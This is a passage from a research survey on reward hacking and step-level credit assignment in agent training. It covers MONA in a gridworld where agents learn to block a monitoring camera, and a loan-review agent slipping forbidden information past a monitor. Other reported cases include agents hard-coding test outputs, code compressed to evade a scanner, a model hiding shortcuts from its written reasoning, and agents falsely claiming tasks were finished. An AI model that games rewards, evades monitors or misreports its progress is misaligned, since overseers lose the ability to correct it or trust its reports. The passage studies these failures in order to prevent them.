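A second experiment used longer tasks in a much simpler world. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in.

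To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the value of each state under a policy that always delivers one box and stops, and used that value as the overseer's estimate. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy deliver its box, so the move gets no extra approval, even though the calculation doesn't identify it as cheating.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses the data that the researchers released on neural-network agents trained with PPO. The agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent did the intended task in 99.9% of cases and never hacked the reward.

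MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and with MONA the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch needed. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

### Longer horizons and noisy approval

As a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, an engineer can let the agent optimise over only the next M steps, so that rewards beyond step M have no direct weight. A discount factor above 0 has no such cutoff, so a large enough distant reward could still make preparing a hack worthwhile.

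In the camera world, the researchers calculated the best behaviour for every horizon M from 1 to 50. With accurate approval, agents did the intended task at M = 1. They switched to blocking the camera once M was long enough to cover the steps between blocking it and collecting the extra reward.

They then added random noise to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, which is large given that a wasted move lowers the value of a state by only about 0.01. Agents with a very short horizon now often failed at the task, and a longer horizon helped because it let them consider the real reward for a delivered box. Even with noise, agents did the task without hacking over a range of horizons, which Lindner puts at roughly 5 to 15 steps. The range shrank as the noise increased.

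Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but calls random noise a fairly harmless kind of error. Random errors are unlikely to favour every step of a particular hack, but an overseer with a consistent blind spot, which the experiment doesn't test, could approve the same bad move each time.

When the hack required blocking the camera with two or three boxes, longer horizons were safe. An engineer working on a real task wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious value of M.

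A longer horizon usually gives a more capable agent, but not always. In an example from the paper, one path pays +1, −10 and +100, and the other pays −1, +10 and −100:

| Steps considered | First path | Second path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

An agent that considers one step gets the best possible total by luck, while an agent that considers two gets the worst.

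### Approval that depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, an agent reviewing loan applications learned under ordinary training to get forbidden information past a monitor. MONA prevented this, except when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the agent's summary. In that case, the agent had no reason to coordinate with its own later steps, but it could still earn approval by influencing the frozen model's decision.

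Math-Shepherd's step labels, and advantages estimated from sampled continuations, depend on outcomes in the same way. Exact advantages preserve the ranking of policies by measured outcome. This is useful if the measurement is trustworthy, but if it rewards a hack, the advantages will too. So whether a designer should derive step scores from outcomes depends on how much they trust the measurement.

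Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of the action's usefulness if the agent continues | The overseer can misjudge the plan |
| The prediction of a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
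| The result when the overseer finishes the task | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of how useful an action will be to be the right choice in many cases. They tested only some of these options and leave it to others to compare them in a realistic setting.

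### Objections and replies

MONA agents can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see in advance. The standard example of such a strategy is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because, when the reward is imperfect, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward. Go doesn't have this problem, since its rules define winning exactly and any strategy that wins is a good one.

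The loss may be smaller than the example suggests, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. Lindner says this happens to him with research proposals. Filan suggests measuring the effect by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes. The theorem on reference policies guarantees only that the agent would be no worse than the amateur.

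Single-step hacking remains possible. In the test-writing experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output. The length penalty discouraged this, and a reviewer could spot it by reading one program. Other single-step hacks are harder to remove. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that agents trained on a model's scores for each reply learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once, in long conversations as in single replies.

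The protection also depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day of autonomous work, an agent can tamper with a sensor and benefit from it within that step, and MONA won't prevent this. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. His example is judging an agent's approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. Shorter steps are easier to judge but require more judgements, and nobody knows how short they would need to be for a system far more capable than its overseers.

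Richard Ngo, whose objection Filan discusses with Lindner, argues that a hack can also exploit the overseer's predictions about what a step will lead to. Suppose an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book by an AI system and approves it, correctly predicting a bestseller but not realising that the book will be propaganda. The system is then rewarded for starting a harmful plan even though γ is 0. Lindner agrees that this is possible but thinks training is unlikely to produce such plans, because the first steps of a hack usually look strange.

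Filan points out that the danger is greatest when an overseer foresees the high reward but not the method of getting it, as a prediction market might. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the preparation for it, and one who understands the method will reject that preparation. Lindner thinks human overseers rarely foresee the reward without the method, but neither he nor Filan has data on how often this happens.

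Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems posed limited risks and their reward hacks were mostly detectable, so they advised developers to improve monitoring first. That advice depends on hacks staying detectable as agents take on longer tasks.

They also warn against using a monitor's verdict as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. If a scanner penalises an agent for sending out malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks compression helps with the task.

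### Later work

Few follow-ups have been published. In the comments on the Farquhar, Lindner and Shah post, a team member wrote that the core members had moved on to other work and hoped that others would test MONA on more realistic tasks. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn training for future work and suggests that hacking may become more pronounced when an agent can exploit a reward through a sequence of actions.

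Heath reproduced the simplest version of the camera experiment, then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

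This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. As he notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can identify a hack.

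## How well step scores track final outcomes

Most methods that score steps are built on the assumption that a higher score means a better chance of success. MONA is an exception, because its scores are deliberately not designed to match the measured outcome. Researchers usually check whether scores track success by training an agent on them and seeing how well it does, but if the agent does badly, the cause may be either the scores or the training. A score that predicts success in old attempts may also stop predicting it once an agent is trained to raise it.

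### Step scores and action values

*QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler et al., 2026) tests scoring methods without training anything, by checking whether they rank actions in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy. In the choice between the two repair routes, a method passes if it scores route B above route A, whatever the two numbers are.

One study compared 21 methods of scoring steps, from seven families, in four environments, using six open-weight models and more than 1,200 experiments. Some methods use the model's own confidence as the score, and others compare the meanings of texts. Simple prompts did better than recent methods from the research literature for models of every size and in every environment. Anyone who proposes a new way of scoring steps should therefore compare it with a simple prompt first.

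A score can get a perfect result on this test and still be unsafe to train on. Q-values themselves would get one, but in a two-step task that Jia and colleagues constructed, an agent that maximises the sum of Q-values takes the worse path. The result also depends on the reference policy. Suppose a strong agent succeeds 80% of the time on route B and 70% on route A, while a weak agent, which often gets lost on the longer route B, succeeds 30% of the time on B and 60% on A. A score that agrees with the strong agent's Q-values favours route B, so training the weak agent on it would at first make that agent worse.

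### How far a trajectory fixes its outcome

Even an ideal score can't predict an outcome that is not yet determined. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, measured how well the record of an attempt predicts its outcome. They collected 50 attempts per task from each of three models and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on about 33 attempts and tested them on the rest, so a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising easy tasks.

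The best simple classifiers scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 86 to 95% of the time on customer service and function calling, and 77 to 85% of the time on AgentClinic, a simulation of medical diagnosis. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Those classifiers took whole attempts as input, but Gill and colleagues also trained a model, Precog-RM, to predict the outcome partway through and stop an attempt once it was at least 90% confident. In customer service it stopped 45% of attempts early, which saved 20% of the steps, and its predictions were right for 84% of the attempts it stopped. On AgentClinic its early predictions were hardly better than chance.

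To find out why, Gill and colleagues reran the last turn of finished attempts in AgentClinic, where an agent playing a doctor questions a patient, may order tests and then gives a diagnosis. They removed the diagnosis and had the same model write it ten more times. If the interview had determined the outcome, all ten diagnoses would have received the same grade. The table covers 200 interviews per model, and its last column shows the best result any predictor could achieve from the interview alone.

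| Model | All ten grades the same | Between 20% and 80% correct | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

For about a third of GPT-5-mini's interviews, the result still depended heavily on how the model happened to phrase its last turn. In such a case, a step score of 0.5 just before the diagnosis could be exactly right without indicating whether the attempt will succeed. A scorer's failure to predict outcomes is therefore weak evidence against it unless we know how predictable the outcomes were at that point. Ten repetitions also can't distinguish certainty from near certainty, because a diagnosis that is right 97% of the time will be right in all ten about 74% of the time.

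The interview sometimes had little effect on the result. When the researchers removed the ability to order tests, GPT-5-mini's success showed no confirmed drop of more than 10 points in 124 of the 150 scenarios. Some smaller drops may have gone undetected, but a rubric that gives credit for every sensible test would often reward good practice that hardly changed the diagnosis.

### Why logs may not reveal a step's contribution

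Predicting the outcome is also different from knowing what a step contributed to it, as in the earlier example of the server whose hidden setting is on half the time. The table shows what each action would lead to in the two possible worlds:

| Setting | What the agent does | World 1: restart / leave alone | World 2: restart / leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarts | Success / failure | Success / success |
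| Off | Leaves alone | Success / success | Failure / success |

In world 1, restarting raises the chance of success by 1 when the setting is on and by 0 when it is off, an average of +1/2. In world 2, the average is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same logs because the agent never takes the actions that would lead to a failure. A process reward model trained on these logs would predict every outcome correctly, but we couldn't use it to tell whether restarting helps. Zhang proves that the same is true of any other method limited to such logs.

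More logs of the same kind wouldn't help. To estimate an action's contribution from logs, the logs must record everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and the agent must sometimes take each action in each situation. These logs omit the setting. Even if the agent printed it before every action, the second requirement would not be met, because this agent never restarts the server when the setting is off.

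Trying both actions from the same restored state, as described earlier, solves both problems. Sawarni and colleagues solve them without saved states, using randomised reviews.

Zhang warns that people use "replay" for three different operations. Feeding the model the same text again doesn't restore the exact internal state it was generating from, and restoring that state doesn't restore files or running processes. Only restoring a saved copy of the environment brings back the server's setting. A step's contribution also depends on the alternative action and on which policy finishes the task, so it can be positive for one agent and zero for another.

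Restoring the state removes the bias but leaves the noise. If each action succeeds about half the time, the difference between two actions after 4 runs of each has a standard error of 0.35. Reducing that to 0.05 for a single step takes 200 runs of each action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) shows this noise in a firefighting simulation. The researchers split their replays into two independent halves and compared the credits from each. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.002, 0.147, −0.449 and 0.104 in four versions of the simulation. In 126 of 256 cases, all twenty available actions led to the same return, so no action deserved more credit than another.

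Sometimes nobody can check a step even afterwards. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider an agent that keeps changing a website and learns only from noisy experiments whether each change increased the average user's activity. The same data can fit different numbers of good changes, so they estimate upper and lower bounds on that number. They express their evidence as e-values. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim being tested is true, so a large one is evidence against the claim.

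In one simple version, each of M changes adds max(0, 2 − e)/M to the upper bound on the share of good changes, where e is the evidence against the claim that the change helped. Suppose six of an agent's ten changes have inconclusive experiments with e = 1, and the other four have e = 3. The upper bound is then 60%. A judge that scored all ten changes would give a more precise figure, but the data would not support the extra precision.

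### Partial credit and full completion

Long benchmarks offer a simpler comparison, because the same program can grade both partial progress and completion. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, built 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data pipeline. The grader gives each subtask k a score r_k from 0 to 1 and a weight w_k, and the reward is the weighted average:

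R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95. Across 17 models, the number of tasks solved and the mean reward had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Some of the correlation is automatic, because every solved task also raises the mean reward.

Several models solved the same number of tasks but had different mean rewards. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both solved none, but their mean rewards were 0.25 and 0.10. Five of Kimi K2.6's attempts scored between 0.75 and 0.95, including one at 0.94. Four models solved one task each, and their mean rewards ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. That range may be noise, because a mean over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04 if rewards vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3.

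Models with similar mean rewards can also solve different numbers of tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks and the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had mean rewards of 0.69 and 0.67, but GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. On 30 tasks that require an agent to reproduce the behaviour of an unseen program, all 15 models together averaged 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading.

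Li and colleagues take this gap as a sign that pass-or-fail grading discards useful progress. Whether partial progress is useful depends on what the work is for. In one task, an agent answers questions on four legal matters in 70 stages, and a client might be glad to have 50 correct answers. But a program that reproduces two thirds of the required behaviour may be useless. In that case, partial credit is only a surrogate, valuable to the extent that it predicts later success.

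There is some evidence that step scores track final outcomes within a single attempt. The newer version ran the grader every 30 minutes, and the mean reward rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. Of 693 attempts, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first check, and 60 reached the threshold for success only after it. In 65 attempts, the final reward was more than 0.05 below the reward at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin earlier work.

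Partial credit also depends partly on speed. In the first version, 79% of the unsolved attempts were still running when time ran out. In the second version, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ranked fourth with a three-hour limit but would have ranked ninth with a one-hour limit. Its low early scores reflect slow responses more than wrong actions, since it needed fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

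Step scores can help show where agents fail, which varies between benchmarks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* recorded 90 near misses and 50 solved tasks, whereas *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, found that failures cluster in the early stages.

The agents judged their own progress poorly. In the newer version, 92% of claims to have finished came from attempts that never passed. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because agents could continue after a false claim and claim again. GPT-6 Astra did so an average of 24 times per unsolved attempt.

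### Better attempts without better single actions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that training may raise the success rate without raising the average step score. If step scores track outcomes, both should rise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on final outcomes, then put the original and trained models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each.

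The researchers used two environments where they could score a single action reliably. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a small grid with holes in it, and the researchers could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, an agent writes a program over several turns, and they scored each turn's code by the share of tests it passed. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the outcome reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

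The trained model was better than the original at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model chose the better next action in 65.7% of situations in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. From the same mistakes in DeepCoder-MT, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

Both findings can be true because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, by the performance difference lemma. Suppose a trained agent loses 0.002 on each of 50 ordinary steps and gains 0.13 on each of two steps where it used to make mistakes. Its success rate rises by 16 percentage points, even though it does worse on 50 of the 52 steps.

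Part of the decline may also come from how the steps were scored. The FrozenLake values use γ = 0.95, so a longer but safer path scores lower. They are also calculated as if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, so it gets no credit for avoiding holes it might later fall into. In DeepCoder-MT, test code that reveals a bug can help the next turn but pass few tests itself.

The loss has practical consequences when turns are limited. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them:

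| Environment | Original, quarter | Trained, quarter | Original, all | Trained, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Function calling | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

An agent that relies on correcting its mistakes needs time to do so. It is also a poor choice for work with irreversible steps, such as payments, however high its success rate.

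Rewarding each move in FrozenLake by its exact value largely removed the weakness under tight turn limits. Such values are rarely available for realistic tasks. In function calling, where nobody could calculate them, GiGPO did about as well as GRPO. A simpler remedy was to keep the outcome as the only reward and vary the turn limit at random between 10% and 100% of the full limit during training. Compared with standard training, this raised success by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and by about 1 point when it had all of them. In DeepCoder-MT, the average step score no longer fell, so the decline seems to come from training with a generous limit rather than from rewarding only outcomes.

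### What happens when an agent trains on the scores

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, followed a step score and the outcome through a whole training run. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to edit film trailers and tested it on films it hadn't seen. The tasks included choosing shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The outcome score compared the result with the released trailer, used the verdict of a language model, or did both. A second language model judged every turn, and the training algorithm combined its score with the outcome in the same way as iStar. In one run the weight on the step scores stayed at 0.5. In another it fell from 0.5 to 0 between updates 20 and 30 of 50. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1:

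| Training | Choosing shots | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| With step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| With step scores, falling weight | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome fell, much as in the surrogate paradox. The judge gave higher scores to turns in which the agent inspected the footage and reasoned carefully. Rewarding these turns helped at first, but later the agent made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under outcome-only training, and often reached its limit before delivering anything.

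This is probably a single-step form of reward hacking. The algorithm compares each turn's score only with those of other attempts at the same turn, and doesn't add in scores from later turns. So the agent gains nothing directly from a longer attempt. But if the judge scores one more inspection higher than handing in the work, the agent learns to keep inspecting. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because it also rewards whatever looks best to the overseer at each step.

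Some loss of accuracy under training is unavoidable. Suppose a score is the true value of an attempt plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The correlation between score and value is then 0.71. If training selects attempts that score 10 points above average, their true value is only 5 points above average, and the other 5 points are error. Independent error shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it. The outcome falls only if the agent can increase the error through its own behaviour, as it did here by inspecting more footage.

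Reducing the weight on step scores to 0 kept most of their early benefit. Nearly all of the gain over outcome-only training came from the task of adding sound and transitions, which had the longest attempts. In the untrained model's attempts at that task, the judge rated 36% of turns as harmful and 17% as helpful, while at most 12% were harmful in the other three tasks. An outcome reward treats the harmful and helpful turns in an attempt alike, so step scores had more to add on this task. The evidence for the exact schedule is weaker, because the researchers chose it after seeing where the first run went wrong, and repeating the evaluation four times doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

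More detailed feedback didn't help by itself. Zhao and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate, token by token, a copy of the original model that received hints. With the reference answer as the hint, the overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. With suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

Predictions of the final outcome did less damage in a test by Gill and colleagues. They trained a customer-service agent with GRPO and let Precog-RM stop attempts early, using the predicted outcome as the reward. The untrained agent succeeded 20.8% of the time. The table shows averages over three training runs:

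| Confidence needed to stop | Attempts always finished | Computing saved | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | All | – | 35.0% |
| 80% | 4 of 16 | 10% | 35.6% |
| 80%, with earlier attempts as examples | None | 47% | 31.9% |
| 70%, with earlier attempts as examples | None | 63% | 28.3% |

Results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so only the last row shows a clear loss. In every version, the reward during training stayed close to or above that of ordinary GRPO, so an engineer would have noticed this loss only by running complete attempts and checking their real outcomes.

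Precog-RM also needs to be trained on the kind of task it scores. When it was trained on customer service and tested on function calling, it scored 0.745, while the same network with random weights scored 0.807. It transferred much better between models working on the same benchmark, which suggests that a team could reuse a scorer more safely for a new agent than for a new kind of work.

Scores that come from the outcome's own checks are less prone to such errors. ProCredit, for example, beat outcome-only GRPO with a fixed weight. A score based on what the agent writes has no such link to the outcome. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts much less often, but it took a larger share of its shortcuts without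 mentioning them.
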